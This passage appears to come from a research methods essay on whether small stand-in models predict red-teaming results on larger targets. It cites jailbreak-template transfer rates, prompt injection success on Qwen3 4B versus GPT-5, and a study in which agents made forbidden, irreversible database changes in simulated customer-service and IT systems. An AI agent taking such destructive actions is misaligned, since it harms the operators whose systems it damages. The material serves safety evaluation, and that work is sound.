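Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the two models' reliabilities, estimated by comparing odd-numbered responses with even-numbered ones. An observed correlation of 0.60 between models with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 would become 0.80.

One study used 150 models with a billion parameters each. Two models that shared their original training and differed only in the random order of examples in later training had a corrected correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the original training used the same data but a different random seed, and to 0.779 when the data differed too. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs when only the later training differed, but in 27% when the original training used a new seed.

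These were jailbreaks on very small models, so the figures may not apply to injections against agents. But they suggest that even a stand-in made with the target's own data and methods could have a different worst weakness. A researcher who needs the strongest attack should therefore check whether the attacks that work best on the stand-in also work best on the target, not just the correlation across all attacks.

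Even if a stand-in agrees with a larger model on average, it may not agree on individual questions. Khaddaj and colleagues compared how training data affected small and large models question by question, and found strong agreement for most of the HellaSwag test but weaker agreement on SQuAD.

### Repeating the check

A stand-in that passes its tests can become unreliable when the vendor updates the target. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026), which concerns models that replace laboratory tests, calls trust in such a model a "measured, perishable relationship" that retraining can void. Schultzberg adds that people who stop testing the target whenever the stand-in gives a clear answer will not notice that the relationship has changed. The remedy is to keep running a random sample of those clear cases on the target.

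### Who has done this?

No published study of prompt injection seems to follow the whole procedure. Hofer and colleagues come close to a matched sample, because they ran their search-based attacks on Qwen3 4B and GPT-5 with the same tasks and checks. The attacks succeeded about 45% of the time on Qwen3 4B and about 5% on GPT-5, which is strong evidence against applying a small model's success rate to a frontier model. However, Hofer and colleagues didn't publish a prediction for GPT-5 beforehand. More often, researchers test only small models and add a caveat, as in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*

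Khurdi's study comes closest to a full example, though it concerns agents that cause damage without an attacker. Khurdi ran agents on 20 tasks in simulated customer service and IT systems, and compared the database before and after each run to check for forbidden, irreversible changes. Khurdi developed the claims on four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, fixed the criteria for success and failure, and then tested three other open models. Khurdi later tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 under the same protocol, but those runs were labelled exploratory in the plan, so they couldn't count as confirmation.

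The smallest model caused damage on 7 of the 20 tasks and Opus on only one, so the smallest model's level of damage didn't carry over to Opus. The claim that damage is intermittent held up better, since no model in the later tests caused damage on every run of any task. Opus caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of its one damaging task, so a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time.

On the first four models, Khurdi found that a single clean run missed a damaging combination of model and task 80% of the time. The figure for the next three models was 57.5%, but it came from five combinations when the plan had required at least eight, so Khurdi calls it underpowered rather than a confirmation. Khurdi also removed an initially favoured finding from the main claims because it failed its criteria.

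Reporting standards don't yet include this kind of check. Evertz and colleagues come closest, advising researchers to limit their claims to the exact models they tested unless they include a diverse and representative set. Li and colleagues propose eight items that every agent safety benchmark should report, including the threat model, utility as well as safety, variation between runs, and a check of any language model used as a judge. None of the eight covers whether results from a small model hold for a larger one.
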